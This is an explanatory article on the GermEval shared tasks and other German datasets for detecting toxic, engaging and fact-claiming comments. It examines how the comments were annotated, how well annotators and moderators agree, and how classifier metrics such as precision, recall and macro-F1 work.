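# Automated detection of toxic, engaging and fact-claiming comments in German online forums

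## What are these classifiers asked to find in German comments?

News sites, broadcasters and social media platforms use software to sort comments because users post more than any staff can read. The software consists of text classifiers, programs that learn from comments people have sorted by hand. For German, the main public collection of such comments is the dataset of GermEval 2021, a research competition. It holds 4,188 Facebook comments from the page of a political talk show on national public television. Each comment is labeled as toxic or not, engaging or not, and fact-claiming or not.

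The organisers' examples show what the labels are for. One user asks which tech giant a certain man has sold his balls to. Another proposes that the buyer and seller of a home split the estate agent's fee, since both profit from the agent's work. A third says the politician Winfried Kretschmann has reported an interim result from three university hospitals that children seem to catch the coronavirus less often than their parents. A fourth writes only "hmm" and that they can't follow. A moderator has to decide whether to remove the first comment, whether to highlight the second and whether to have somebody check the third, but doesn't need to do anything about the fourth.

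### The three labels

A toxic comment is one that people have labelled as uncivil under a stated scheme, so what counts as toxic depends on the scheme. The scheme described in *Overview of the GermEval 2021 Shared Task on the Identification of Toxic* (Risch, Stoll and colleagues, 2021) covers insults and discrimination, but also sarcasm and the repeated use of capitals. Anger alone does not make a comment toxic, and the paper's example of a non-toxic comment comes from a user who is furious that nobody listens to schoolgirls.

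An engaging comment argues, informs, proposes a solution or shows respect, and so may be worth highlighting. In earlier research, a comment was engaging if it made readers reply or click thumbs up or thumbs down. Risch and colleagues shifted the focus from readers' reactions to the comment itself, which should meet standards of rationality, reciprocity and mutual respect. A provocation that draws two hundred furious replies is therefore highly engaging in the older sense but probably not at all in the newer one.

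A fact-claiming comment makes a claim that can be checked, whether or not it is true. A comment can have more than one of the three labels. One that insults a minister, gives a reason and cites a wrong figure would have all three. The file that GermEval (2021) released therefore has a separate column for each label, with a 0 or a 1 for each comment.

### From offensive tweets to three labels and beyond

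GermEval is a series of competitions in German language processing that began in 2014. The organisers publish labelled texts, withhold the labels of a second batch, and rank teams by how well their programs predict the withheld labels. In the first round on offensive language, Wiegand, Siegel and Ruppenhofer (2018), in *Overview of the GermEval 2018 Shared Task on the Identification of Offensive*, asked teams to find the offensive tweets among 8,541 and then classify them as mere swearing, insults, or abuse of people as members of a group. Struß, Siegel and colleagues (2019), in *Overview of GermEval Task 2, 2019 Shared Task on the Identification of*, added 7,025 tweets and asked whether the offence was explicit or only implied. The 2021 round used Facebook comments and three labels. Gross, Petrak and colleagues (2024), in *GermEval2024 Shared Task*, took 7,984 comments from the forums of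 the Austrian daily *Der Standard* and asked teams to detect sexism. In 2025 there were two competitions on user posts. Felser, Spranger and Siegel (2025), in *Overview of the GermEval 2025 Shared Task on Harmful Content Detection*, used 11,551 tweets from the network of a right-wing extremist group and looked for calls to action, attacks on the democratic order and approval of violence. Clausen, Scheffler and Wiegand (2025), in *Overview of the GermEval 2025 Shared Task on Candy Speech Detection*, searched 46,286 YouTube comments for "candy speech", their term for expressions that encourage or praise others. The harmful-content task returned in 2026 with defamation as a fourth subtask, according to *GermEval Shared Task, Workshops, and Tutorials* (2026), the programme of KONVENS, the conference that hosts the series.

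In most of these rounds, classifiers look for undesirable comments. The 2021 organisers added the engaging and fact-claiming labels because finding offensive comments is only part of a moderator's work, and they wanted research to cover more of it. For the engaging label, they argue that reasoned and respectful comments help keep an exchange constructive and can even make readers think better of the article above them, so moderators want to find such comments and make them more visible. For the fact-claiming label, they argue that platforms are under pressure to act against misinformation, and that a program that picks out comments with something to check would save human fact-checkers from reading the rest.

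The evidence that moderators wanted this is rather thin. For engaging comments, Risch and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Risch and Ralf Krestel, and for fact-claiming comments, they describe the pressure on platforms without citing a source. The gap they saw in the research was real, though. Four years later, Clausen and colleagues still found many methods for detecting and censoring negative speech and much less work on promoting supportive speech.

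### Toxic, hateful, illegal, untrue

A comment labelled toxic is not necessarily hateful, illegal or false. People often confuse these categories, and a forum that does so will misinterpret its classifier's results.

Hate speech is the nearest neighbour. Demus, Pitz and colleagues (2022), in *DeTox*, a dataset of 10,278 German tweets, had annotators judge the two separately. They defined toxicity as the potential of a comment to "poison" a conversation, by provoking aggressive replies or driving people out of it, and measured it on a scale from 1 to 5. Hate speech they defined as an attack on persons or groups, or their disparagement, by way of characteristics attributed to the group. Either can occur without the other. The remark about the tech giant is toxic and attacks no group. In the other direction, disparagement can come in a friendly voice: one of the sexist comments that Gross and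 colleagues print merely observes that "we definitely have a dashing Minister of Justice". (The word "toxic" is itself unstable here, since a 4 out of 5 for poisoning a conversation and a 1 for incivility in the GermEval file are not the same measurement.)

The law does not provide a settled definition either. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) compares several official definitions. The Council of Europe's focuses on spreading or justifying hatred based on intolerance, while the United Nations' focuses on attacks or pejorative language aimed at someone's identity. The United Nations also notes that no universally agreed legal definition exists. Legal systems mostly regulate narrower, overlapping categories such as threats, incitement and group defamation.

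German criminal law treats insult, defamation and intentional defamation as separate offences, in sections 185 to 187 of the criminal code (the Strafgesetzbuch, or StGB). Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026) explain in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* that the three differ mainly in whether the statement is an opinion or a factual claim, and in whom the speaker addresses. The annotators of the 2026 defamation data made six yes-or-no decisions for each tweet, including whether the target can hold a right to honour, whether the statement disparages that target, and how freedom of expression weighs against the target's honour. Very few of these decisions concern tone. Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026) stress in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* that the label depends on the criminal-law standard, not on whether a tweet merely feels offensive. The training tweets came from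 a right-wing extremist network, yet only 415 of 3,263, or 12.7%, met the standard.

A case from *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026) shows how much the two judgements can differ. The statement calls for violence against "German potatoes", a slur for ethnic Germans. The relevant provision of Section 130 of the criminal code, on incitement to hatred, requires an attacking action, a protected target, and suitability to disturb the public peace. The call for violence meets the first requirement, and Germans meet the second as a protected national group. According to the paper, the third is not met because a demographic majority does not face a realistic threat of exclusion. The statement is therefore not punishable incitement under that provision, though hardly any moderator would leave it up.

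Conversely, a soberly worded lie about a named person may be a crime but contain nothing that a toxicity classifier would detect. Judging such cases takes training. Demus and colleagues report that criminal relevance was among the hardest categories for their annotators, who had no legal background. In *A Novel Dataset for Classifying German Hate Speech Comments with Criminal Relevance* (Kums et al., 2025), public prosecutors sorted 351 comments before trained students sorted another 839. The four openly available models that Gnadt and colleagues tested also had difficulty, missing between 26% and 57% of the criminally relevant posts even when their instructions included the legal steps.

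Risch and colleagues state that their third subtask is neither fact-checking nor fake news detection, so a comment's label doesn't depend on whether its claim is true. The comment about children and the coronavirus counts as fact-claiming because someone could look up the study, and it would still count if the hospitals had found the opposite.

### Who decides what counts as correct

Annotators are people who label comments according to written guidelines. A gold label is the label a benchmark treats as correct, and every score in this field measures agreement with gold labels, not toxicity itself.

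Gold labels are produced in different ways and are sometimes wrong. In 2018 most tweets had a single annotator, one of the three organisers, whereas in 2025 four annotators judged each tweet and Felser and colleagues kept those on which a majority agreed. After the 2019 competition, Struß and colleagues discovered errors in about 2.9% of the labels in that year's new training data. The GermEval page for 2021 labels the same comment, a sneer at mothers with "at best" the level of a third-year primary pupil, as engaging in the sample of the file format and as not engaging in the list of examples. For sexism, Gross and colleagues assume no single true label, and they asked teams to predict the distribution of the annotators' judgements.

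To find out how far annotators agree, researchers have several of them label the same comments. The raw share of matching labels flatters them, because two people who mark nearly everything "not toxic" will match most of the time without reading a word. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for full agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators label 100 comments and differ on ten. If half of their labels are "toxic", chance would make them differ on about 50 comments, and alpha is about 0.80. If only a tenth are "toxic", chance would make them differ on about 18, and the same ten disagreements give an alpha of about 0.45. Values above 0.667 are considered good under a common rule of thumb, which Gross and colleagues cite.

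### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier typically gives a new comment a score between 0 and 1 for each label. A higher score means the comment more closely resembles training comments with that label. The score is not necessarily a probability. Among comments that score 0.8 for toxicity, annotators might call well over or under 80% toxic. Somebody has to choose the threshold above which the software flags a comment. Large language models generate text, so they can write out the label without giving a score. However, Gnadt and colleagues had to set aside just under 1% of their models' replies because they contained no readable answer.

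Take an invented forum with 1,000 comments, of which 200 have the gold label "toxic". At a given threshold the classifier flags 250 comments.

| | Gold label: toxic | Gold label: not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 150 true positives | 100 false positives |
| **Not flagged** | 50 false negatives | 700 true negatives |

Precision is the share of flagged comments that deserve the flag, here 150 of 250, or 60%. Recall is the share of comments deserving a flag that get one, here 150 of 200, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of comments not deserving a flag that get one, here 100 of 800, or 12.5%. This rate matters to an ordinary user who wonders how likely an acceptable comment is to be flagged. It is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are mistaken, here 40%, which matters to a moderator working through a queue.

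Lowering the threshold means the classifier misses fewer toxic comments but wrongly flags more acceptable ones. It might then catch 180 of the 200 toxic comments but also flag 240 acceptable ones, raising recall to 90% and lowering precision to 43%. Precision also depends on how common toxic comments are. In a calmer forum with only 40 toxic comments in 1,000, the same recall of 75% and the same false-positive rate of 12.5% produce 30 correct flags and 120 wrong ones, a precision of 20%. Precision on a benchmark where a third of the comments are toxic is therefore a poor guide to precision in a forum where hardly any are.

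Competitions need a single number to rank by. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a poor choice, because it rewards a program for siding with the majority. In the first invented forum the classifier is right on 850 comments, and a program that never flags anything is right on 800. GermEval's organisers have mostly ranked by macro-F1 instead. F1 combines precision and recall into one figure, their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

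F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score is 0.67 for the toxic class and 0.90 for the non-toxic class. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two, 0.78, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. The program that never flags anything scores 0.44.

Risch and colleagues calculate macro-F1 a little differently. They average precision and recall separately over the classes, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages, which in the invented forum yields 0.79 instead of 0.78. The gap is small, but teams in these competitions often finish within a point of each other, so comparing such close scores between years means little unless the formula is the same.

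## How were the comments of the main benchmark labelled?

All the comments in GermEval 2021 come from one talk show's Facebook page. The show's staff post about an edition, and viewers reply to the post or to one another. They write mostly about the evening's topic, but also about the guests' performance and the programme itself. Few comments are long. *FHAC at GermEval 2021* (Bornheim, Grieger and Bialonski, 2021) reports only 49 comments of more than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, along with 18 duplicates.

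The organisers collected the comments in two batches. The 3,244 training comments date from January to July 2019 according to Risch and colleagues, or February to July according to the GermEval website. The 944 test comments date from September to December 2020. Using separate periods made the test harder than a random split of one batch would have, because comments on the same edition share names and catchwords, and a classifier can score well just by recognising them. The organisers chose the harder test because it is closer to a moderator's situation, in which software trained on past discussions has to sort comments on new topics.

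They also considered whether a few prolific users might distort the data. If one person writes most of the toxic comments, a classifier can learn to recognise that person's style instead of toxicity. Seemann, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *The problem of varying annotations to identify abusive language*, describe a Twitter dataset in which one user wrote 44% of the sexist posts and another wrote 96% of the racist ones. Risch and colleagues think it unlikely here, because different people comment on different editions, and they count 157 especially active users in 141 discussion threads. This is somewhat reassuring, but outsiders can't check how many comments each user wrote, because the organisers removed all user IDs and replaced links to users, the show and its host with placeholders. Seemann and colleagues recommend giving each user an invented ID, which would have protected the users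 and still allowed the check.

### Sixteen features, three labels

The annotators looked for specific features in each comment rather than deciding directly whether it was toxic, and the organisers then merged the features into the three labels. The features came from a codebook by Lena Wilms, Dominique Heinbach and Marc Ziegele of Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf. The codebook draws on research into public debate. Its toxic features include both breaches of politeness, such as swearing, and breaches of democratic norms, such as condemning whole groups. Its engaging features are signs of rational argument, attention to what others say, and respect.

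The table shows how often the annotators found each feature, with Krippendorff's alpha in brackets. Both sets of figures come from Risch and colleagues. The 2020 column covers the 1,092 comments originally labelled for the test set, before the organisers cut it to 944.

| Feature | What the annotators looked for | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Toxic** | | **34.5%** | **46.2%** |
| Screaming | capitals used at least twice to suggest volume | 5.0% (0.88) | 9.2% (0.88) |
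| Vulgar language | obscene or boorish words | 5.8% (0.73) | 3.4% (0.86) |
| Insults | swear words, derogatory statements | 6.3% (0.83) | 7.2% (0.83) |
| Sarcasm | ruthless, biting mockery | 12.9% (0.89) | 27.0% (0.73) |
| Discrimination | sweeping condemnation of entire groups | 3.2% (0.83) | 13.3% (0.76) |
| Discrediting | attempts to undermine the credibility of people, groups or ideas | 11.0% (0.83) | 2.4% (none) |
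| Accusation of lying | suggestions that ideas, plans or policies are dishonest | 4.1% (0.84) | 6.9% (0.76) |
| **Engaging** | | **26.6%** | **26.8%** |
| Argument | statements that support or refute a thesis | 15.5% (0.72) | 18.0% (0.80) |
| Additional information | information cited in support of an opinion | 5.6% (0.84) | 3.4% (0.85) |
| Personal experience | experiences or values cited in support of an opinion | 3.8% (0.86) | 2.3% (0.69) |
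| Solution proposal | constructive, realistic proposals | 2.7% (0.88) | 5.3% (0.77) |
| Empathy | serious attempts to understand a view or feeling | 0.9% (0.86) | 0.9% (0.79) |
| Mutual respect | credit or praise for others | 1.7% (0.86) | 2.2% (0.85) |
| Polite salutation | polite forms of address | 0.9% (1.00) | 1.0% (0.90) |
| **Fact-claiming** | | **34.0%** | **32.3%** |
| Assertion of facts | statements open to proof | 31.2% (0.73) | 31.4% (0.82) |
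| Provision of evidence | information cited in support of an opinion | 5.6% (0.84) | 3.4% (0.85) |

A comment needs only one feature to get the main label, toxic. Two words in capitals or a sarcastic aside are enough, and the released file gives such a comment the same 1 as one that condemns a whole people. Some of the labels look odd to anyone who expects toxicity to mean abuse. Gémes, Kovács and Recski (2022), in *Offensive Text Detection Across Languages and Datasets Using Rule-based and Hybrid Methods*, examined 100 of the comments by hand. Their examples of comments labelled toxic include "Sie sind Hellseher?" ("You're a clairvoyant?") and a remark that it's interesting to hear the woman has a crystal ball, both of which are sarcastic but hardly ruthless.

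How many comments are toxic only because of sarcasm or capitals? The organisers don't say, but their counts set limits. In the 2020 comments the annotators found the other five toxic features 362 times in total. Even if each of these fell on a different comment, 142 of the 504 toxic comments (28%) would have nothing against them except sarcasm, capitals or both. The true number could be as high as 359, since discrimination alone accounts for 145 comments. For 2019 the same reasoning gives somewhere between 127 and 582 of the 1,122 toxic comments. (This assumes that the seven features are the whole list. The organisers' text also mentions threats of violence, for which their table has no row.)

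So a classifier trained on these labels will treat mockery as a reason to flag a comment. That may suit some forums, but probably not one whose regulars enjoy a bit of mockery.

### Two comments, step by step

Bornheim and colleagues print two of the training comments with their labels. The file doesn't record which features the annotators found, so what follows is a reconstruction.

The first comment says that Ms Barley, with her "dummdreisten überheblichen Grinsen" (roughly, her brazen, arrogant grin), was really unbearable. An annotator would check the toxic features first. The comment contains no words in capitals, and "dummdreist" is rude but not obscene. But the comment makes a derogatory statement about a person, which counts as an insult, and that is enough for the toxic label whether or not it also discredits her. The comment has no engaging features, since the writer offers no argument,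 evidence, experience, proposal or praise. It also makes no factual claim, because nobody could prove that a grin is unbearable. These judgements match the published labels, which are toxic, not engaging and not fact-claiming.

The second comment opens by saying that somebody is going round in circles, then says that a landlord can simply add the 7 percent to the rent because supply and demand put landlords in a strong position. The comment is engaging because the writer argues for a thesis by giving a reason, and it is fact-claiming because one could look up whether a landlord can pass on the cost. The opening is harder to label. It is a jab at another user, and an annotator could well take it for an attempt to undermine that user's credibility, which would make the whole comment toxic under the one-feature rule. The annotators evidently didn't read it that way, since the published labels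 are only engaging and fact-claiming. I think their reading is sensible, but the short definition of discrediting doesn't require it.

### Comments with more than one label

The landlord comment is not unusual in having two labels. Morgan, Ranasinghe and Zampieri (2021), in *WLV-RIT at GermEval 2021*, counted every combination in the training data:

| Labels | Comments |
|---|---|
| None | 1,074 |
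| Toxic only | 739 |
| Engaging only | 239 |
| Fact-claiming only | 406 |
| Toxic and engaging | 89 |
| Toxic and fact-claiming | 160 |
| Engaging and fact-claiming | 403 |
| All three | 134 |

Of the 865 engaging comments, 223 are also toxic, about one in four. A forum that moved engaging comments to the top without checking the toxic label would therefore promote many toxic comments too.

The overlap between engaging and fact-claiming is larger, at 537 comments, partly because of the labelling scheme. "Additional information", an engaging feature, and "provision of evidence", a fact-claiming one, have the same definition, counts and alphas, so they are evidently a single judgement counted twice. A comment that cites a source for an opinion automatically gets both labels, as 184 of the 537 do. The rest of the overlap looks genuine, since people who argue tend to mention facts. Without those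 184, 52% of the remaining engaging comments still claim facts, against 30% of all remaining comments.

The double counting has a stranger effect on the fact-claiming label. The annotators found an assertion of fact in 1,013 training comments and evidence in 184, yet only 1,103 comments have the label, so 94 comments contain both and 90 cite evidence without asserting any fact. Those 90 are an odd choice for fact-checking, because the annotators found no verifiable statement in them. Perhaps many are little more than a link.

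### What the annotators saw

Four trained annotators labelled the 2019 comments and six labelled those of 2020. According to Risch and colleagues, the annotators saw the discussion's topic and the user's ID but no further context, although they got some sense of how a discussion was going as they worked through it. This doesn't quite fit with the account of Seemann and colleagues, who say the codebook included an instruction to consider the staff's post and any parent comments. In both accounts, the annotators had more information than a classifier gets, since the released file contains only the text of each comment.

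Seemann and colleagues drew 500 comments at random from the benchmark, half toxic and half not, and compared their labels with the guidelines. They found 41 of the labels (8.2%) questionable. In the tweets from the 2018 and 2019 competitions, the same reviewers questioned only 0.8% and 1.6% of the labels. They attributed most of the difference to missing context. For example, one comment labelled toxic consists of the proverb "Nach mir die Sintflut" ("After me, the flood") and a smiling emoji. Under a post about climate policy, it could be a sarcastic attack on somebody, but on its own it contains none of the seven toxic features.

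The reviewers couldn't see the threads either, so some of the 41 labels may well be right, and the 8.2% is not an error rate. Other cases are harder to defend. Two comments use the word "kotzen" (to puke) to express disgust, one at the news in a programme and the other at talk about left-wing Greens and the AfD, a far-right party. The first is labelled toxic and the second isn't, though Seemann and colleagues see no other sign of abuse in either. Gémes and colleagues' sample has a similar pair. A comment that just complains of "such pointless posts" is labelled toxic, while one that says a man can't act, thinks he knows about everything and is an awful guy is not. Going by the table's definition of an insult, I would have expected the second to be labelled toxic more readily than the first.

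### What the agreement figures cover

According to the reported figures, the annotators agreed well. Every alpha in the table is above the rule-of-thumb threshold of 0.667, and most are above 0.8. The organisers attribute what they call "particularly high data quality" to the training and the reliability tests.

However, they measured agreement on only 105 comments from 2019 and 123 from 2020, which is tolerable for common features but not for rare ones. If the 105 were typical of the whole dataset, about 33 would assert facts, three or four would contain discrimination, and about one would contain a polite salutation. The perfect alpha of 1.00 for polite salutations would then be based on roughly one comment. The organisers may have chosen comments richer in rare features, but they don't report how they chose them or how many annotators labelled each of the other comments.

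The more serious gap is that the organisers give alphas only for the features, and none for the three merged labels that everybody trains and tests on. Participants could therefore report only ranges. Schaefer and Stede (2021), in the *Proceedings of the GermEval 2021 Shared Task*, give 0.73 to 0.90 for toxic comments, but this is the range across features, and we can infer little from it about agreement on toxicity. Agreement on the merged label could be higher or lower than on the features. If one annotator ticks "insult" for the remark about Ms Barley and another ticks "discrediting", they disagree on two features but agree that the comment is toxic. In the comment about the clairvoyant, sarcasm is the only plausible feature, so two annotators who differ on it also differ on the label. The second kind of case is probably common, because many comments may be toxic for sarcasm alone.

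The feature labels would let others work this out, but the organisers released only the three merged labels, and the codebook is available only on request. Without the feature labels, a forum that tolerates sarcasm but removes discrimination can't use the data to train a classifier that separates them, and researchers can't check whether a classifier's mistakes mostly involve mockery. The 2018 and 2019 datasets did at least distinguish profanity, insult and abuse.

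### Did the talk change, or the annotators?

Between the two periods, the share of toxic comments rose from 34.5% to 46.2%, while the shares of engaging and fact-claiming comments hardly changed. Within the toxic label, sarcasm more than doubled, from 12.9% to 27.0%, discrimination quadrupled, from 3.2% to 13.3%, and discrediting fell from 11.0% to 2.4%.

One explanation is that viewers changed how they wrote. By the autumn of 2020 the country was in a pandemic, and the comments concern different editions and topics. The best evidence for this explanation is that screaming rose from 5.0% to 9.2%. Annotators need little interpretation to recognise capitals, which fits the identical alpha of 0.88 in both periods. So some of the change is probably real, although a few users who often write in capitals could produce a rise of that size.

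The other explanation is that the two teams of annotators applied the categories differently, and I find it hard to dismiss for the three big shifts. An annotator could label a sneer at a politician as sarcasm or discrediting, and a sneer at the politician's voters as discrimination too. If the 2020 team tended to choose sarcasm or discrimination where the 2019 team had chosen discrediting, the figures would move in the directions they did. Agreement on sarcasm also fell from 0.89 to 0.73 as its share rose, which suggests that the 2020 annotators were less sure what counted as sarcasm. The table has no alpha for discrediting in the 2020 comments because one person relabelled them for that category. The organisers don't explain what was wrong with the original labels. The drop in discrediting from 11.0% to 2.4% therefore compares the labels of a team of four with those of one person.

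A swap between features can't explain the whole difference, because a comment labelled as sarcasm instead of discrediting still counts as toxic and doesn't change the total. Either there were more toxic comments in 2020, or the annotators also flagged some that the earlier team would have let pass. The high alphas in both periods don't settle this, because they measure agreement within each team, and two consistent teams can still use different thresholds for toxicity. Having the same people label a mixture of comments from both years, without knowing the dates, would help to separate the two explanations, but Risch and colleagues report no such test. Without one, we can't tell whether a classifier that does worse on the 2020 comments is failing to cope with new topics or has correctly learned a definition of toxicity that the later annotators no longer applied.

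### The 148 missing comments

The organisers dropped 148 of the 1,092 comments from 2020 so that each label would be about as common in the test set as in the training data. This lowered the toxic share from 46.2% to 37.1%, compared with 34.6% in the training data. They wanted supervised learning, i.e. learning from labelled examples, to be effective. A classifier trained on data in which a third of the comments are toxic tends to label about a third of new comments as toxic, which would put it at a disadvantage if nearly half were.

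The numbers don't add up, though:

| | Toxic | Not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 504 | 588 | 1,092 |
| **After** | 350 | 594 | 944 |
| **Change** | −154 | +6 | −148 |

Removing 148 comments can't explain why the number of non-toxic comments rose by six. Even if all 148 had been toxic, 356 toxic comments would remain, not 350. Either at least six comments changed from toxic to non-toxic between the two counts, or one of the published tables contains a mistake. The relabelling of discrediting could well be the cause, since a comment whose only toxic feature was discrediting would become non-toxic if it lost that label, but the organisers don't mention a connection. The counts for the other two labels are consistent with a removal of 148. Six comments out of 944 will hardly affect anybody's score.

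The removal itself matters more. Nearly all of the dropped comments must have been toxic, so the organisers removed close to three in ten of the toxic comments, and they don't say how they chose them. The removal also makes the test less realistic than they intended, because a moderator in the autumn of 2020 would have faced a stream in which 46% of comments were toxic. If a classifier caught 75% of toxic comments and wrongly flagged 12.5% of the others, about 84% of its flags would be right on the comments as the annotators first labelled them, but only 78% on the published test set.

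## How far do people agree on what is toxic?

The GermEval 2021 annotators mostly agreed with one another, but they had trained together on one codebook. People without that preparation agree far less. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), Ross, Rist and colleagues showed two groups of internet users potentially hateful messages from the time of the European refugee crisis and asked whether each message was hate speech and whether it should be banned. One group read a definition of hate speech first. This moved their opinions some way towards the definition, but their agreement with one another stayed very low.

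### Six hundred readers and one newsroom

The largest German comparison between ordinary readers and professionals uses comments from the *Rheinische Post*, a major newspaper whose community managers check every comment before it appears. *RP-Mod & RP-Crowd*, by Assenmacher, Niemann and colleagues, covers 85,000 comments of up to 500 characters from November 2018 to June 2020. These include all 7,141 that the newsroom had blocked, and the rest are a random sample of those it had published. RP-Mod contains the newsroom's decisions, and RP-Crowd contains the votes of about 600 crowd workers, who are paid to do short online tasks.

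Each comment got five votes, and no worker judged more than 1,000 comments. To take part, a worker had to sort at least 15 of 20 test comments correctly, and further checks during the work caught people who clicked without reading. The workers first decided whether a comment was publishable. If they thought it wasn't, they chose one or more reasons: sexism, racism, threats, insults, profanity, advertising, or "meta", which covers complaints about the moderation itself. Advertising and meta comments aren't abusive, but the newsroom asked for these categories because such comments spoil discussions.

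Despite the checks, alpha was only 0.19. Two workers who judged the same comment gave the same answer about 84% of the time, but mostly because both would have published it. When one worker rejected a comment, a second rejected it about 29% of the time, compared with 11% for comments in general.

The next table compares the crowd's votes with the newsroom's decisions. The paper's counts are cumulative, so the 28,833 comments listed as rejected by one worker were rejected by at least one. The rows here show the differences between successive counts.

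| Workers who rejected the comment | Comments | Blocked by the newsroom | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 56,167 | 2,507 | 4% |
| 1 of 5 | 17,640 | 1,826 | 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 6,677 | 1,292 | 19% |
| 3 of 5 | 2,888 | 830 | 29% |
| 4 of 5 | 1,209 | 475 | 39% |
| 5 of 5 | 419 | 211 | 50% |

The more workers objected to a comment, the more often the newsroom had blocked it. But the newsroom had published half of the comments that all five workers rejected, and no worker objected to more than a third of the comments it blocked. The figures in the last column would be lower for all comments submitted to the newspaper, because the sample contains every blocked comment but only some of the published ones. Alpha between the workers' majority vote and the newsroom's decision is about 0.21, barely higher than alpha among the workers themselves.

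Assenmacher and colleagues suggest that moderators may follow more complex rules and often know which accounts need watching. A comment that looks harmless on its own may come from a user who has repeatedly tried to start quarrels. Some of the gap may also come from moderators deciding inconsistently. Only one community manager judged each comment, so the data can't be used to measure how often a colleague would have decided differently.

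### Do professionals agree with each other?

The Austrian daily *Der Standard* has tested this on its own moderators. For Schabus, Skowron and Trapp (2017), in *One Million Posts*, four of them labelled 11,773 posts from the paper's forums. The moderators and editors had chosen the categories for their daily work, so these cover more than abuse:

| Category | Posts labelled | Share that fit |
|---|---|---|
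| Negative sentiment | 3,599 | 47% |
| Off-topic | 3,599 | 16% |
| Inappropriate (swearing, insults, threats) | 3,599 | 8% |
| Discriminating | 3,599 | 8% |
| Feedback that may need a reply from staff | 6,038 | 22% |
| Personal stories | 9,336 | 17% |
| Arguments used | 3,599 | 28% |

The shares aren't typical of the forum, since the researchers looked for discussions with many posts of the rarer kinds. The last two categories resemble features of GermEval's engaging label, but its toxic label includes nothing like "off-topic".

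Three moderators first labelled 160 posts as a rehearsal and discussed where they had differed. Each then labelled the same 1,000 posts, drawn at random from a year. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (a chance-corrected measure for two annotators, similar to alpha), was between 0.3 and 0.6. This may be satisfactory for such complex categories, as Schabus and colleagues say, but the moderators worked for the same paper and had just discussed their differences. To get more labelled posts for the same effort, they then divided the remaining posts among themselves. The gold label is therefore a majority vote for the 1,000 shared posts and one moderator's opinion for more than 90% of the dataset.

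Agreement was somewhat higher on the narrower question of sexism. Ten annotators, seven of them forum moderators at *Der Standard* and three experienced in labelling texts, labelled GERMS-AT, the dataset that Gross and colleagues used for their 2024 competition, GerMS-Detect. Most comments received five labels. The annotators gave a comment 0 if it wasn't sexist, and otherwise 1 (mild) to 4 (extreme), depending on how uncomfortable it made them feel. Alpha was 0.59 for sexist against not sexist and 0.64 for the full scale, both below the usual threshold of 0.667.

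The annotators had detailed instructions, set out in *GERMS-AT Annotation Guidelines* by Krenn, Petrak and colleagues. These build on the newspaper's own forum rules and tell annotators neither to explain away an obvious sexist reading nor to imagine one. Under the guidelines, calling the minister of justice "dashing" is sexist, because her looks have nothing to do with the news about her. "Sie müssen echt hübsch sein…" ("they must be really pretty") is not, because "sie" may not refer to women. A comment about driving in deep from below and taking out the batteries is also treated as not sexist, because a sexual meaning is possible but nobody can establish it without the context.

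Moderators who don't share such rules can hardly agree at all. For *PerspectiveMod*, Vecchi, Falk and colleagues (2025) asked five experts from civic platforms, a Reddit forum and academia which of 225 English comments needed moderation. The experts' alpha was 0.04, barely above chance. They were more alike in how many comments they marked, generally under 30%, whereas some crowd workers marked up to 90%. The experts were judging more than toxicity, since they could also step in to broaden a discussion or help a user write more clearly, so the 0.04 isn't directly comparable with *Der Standard*'s figures. Still, the contrast suggests that moderators agree because they share a rulebook rather than because they are professionals.

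Training seems to help too. In *With or Without the Crowd?*, Niemann-Lenz, Dittrich and Scheper (2023) gave 300 tweets about abortion to four trained students and 150 untrained crowd workers. Alpha averaged 0.83 for the students and 0.64 for the crowd. However, the two groups differed in more than training, and the task included counting question marks and exclamation marks, which is much easier than recognising toxicity. Coders could also agree without giving the intended answer, and average accuracy was only about 62% when measured against labels that two researchers had agreed on. The difficulty of a category affected the results much more than the coder's characteristics did.

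### From five votes to one label

A classifier usually learns from one label per comment, so somebody has to combine the annotators' votes. In this invented example, five annotators give the comment about being really pretty 0, 0, 0, 2 and 3. The right-hand column shows the results if the third annotator rates it mildly sexist instead. The rules for combining the votes are those of GerMS-Detect.

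| Rule | Votes 0, 0, 0, 2, 3 | Votes 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority: sexist if most annotators say so | not sexist | sexist |
| Any-vote: sexist if at least one says so | sexist | sexist |
| Unanimity: sexist only if all say so | not sexist | not sexist |
| Most frequent label from 0 to 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Do the annotators disagree? | yes | yes |
| Distribution, sexist or not | 40% sexist | 60% sexist |
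| Distribution over 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60, 0, 20, 20, 0% | 40, 20, 20, 20, 0% |

With the first set of votes, the comment is acceptable under the majority rule and sexist under the any-vote rule. When one annotator changes one rating slightly, the majority label reverses, although the share of annotators who call the comment sexist changes by only 20 percentage points. Two of the rules also conflict in the right-hand column, where most annotators call the comment sexist but the most frequent label is still 0, because the three who object don't agree on how bad it is.

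A gold label that requires unanimity can also depend on which annotators are asked. *Detecting Sexism in German Online Newspaper Comments with Open-Source Text Embeddings* (Bremm, Blaneck and colleagues, 2024) quotes a comment in Austrian dialect that jokes about "old, horny nuns". Nine of ten annotators called it sexist, eight of them strongly or extremely so, but one gave it a 0, so under the unanimity rule it is not sexist. If *Der Standard* had asked only five of the ten, chosen at random, there would have been a 50% chance of leaving out the dissenter and labelling the comment sexist.

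The share of comments labelled abusive depends heavily on how many votes the label requires. In RP-Crowd, 34% of comments are abusive if one vote is enough, 13% if two are needed, 5% if three are needed and 0.5% if all five are needed. Assenmacher and colleagues trained classifiers with thresholds of two and three votes, so the 6,677 comments with exactly two votes count as abusive for one classifier and acceptable for the other. They also propose raising the threshold to remedy low agreement. At five votes agreement is perfect, but only because the comments on which people differed have been dropped. AustroTox, a set of Austrian comments with an alpha of 0.49, also discards split votes. A forum can't discard such comments because it has to decide about them too.

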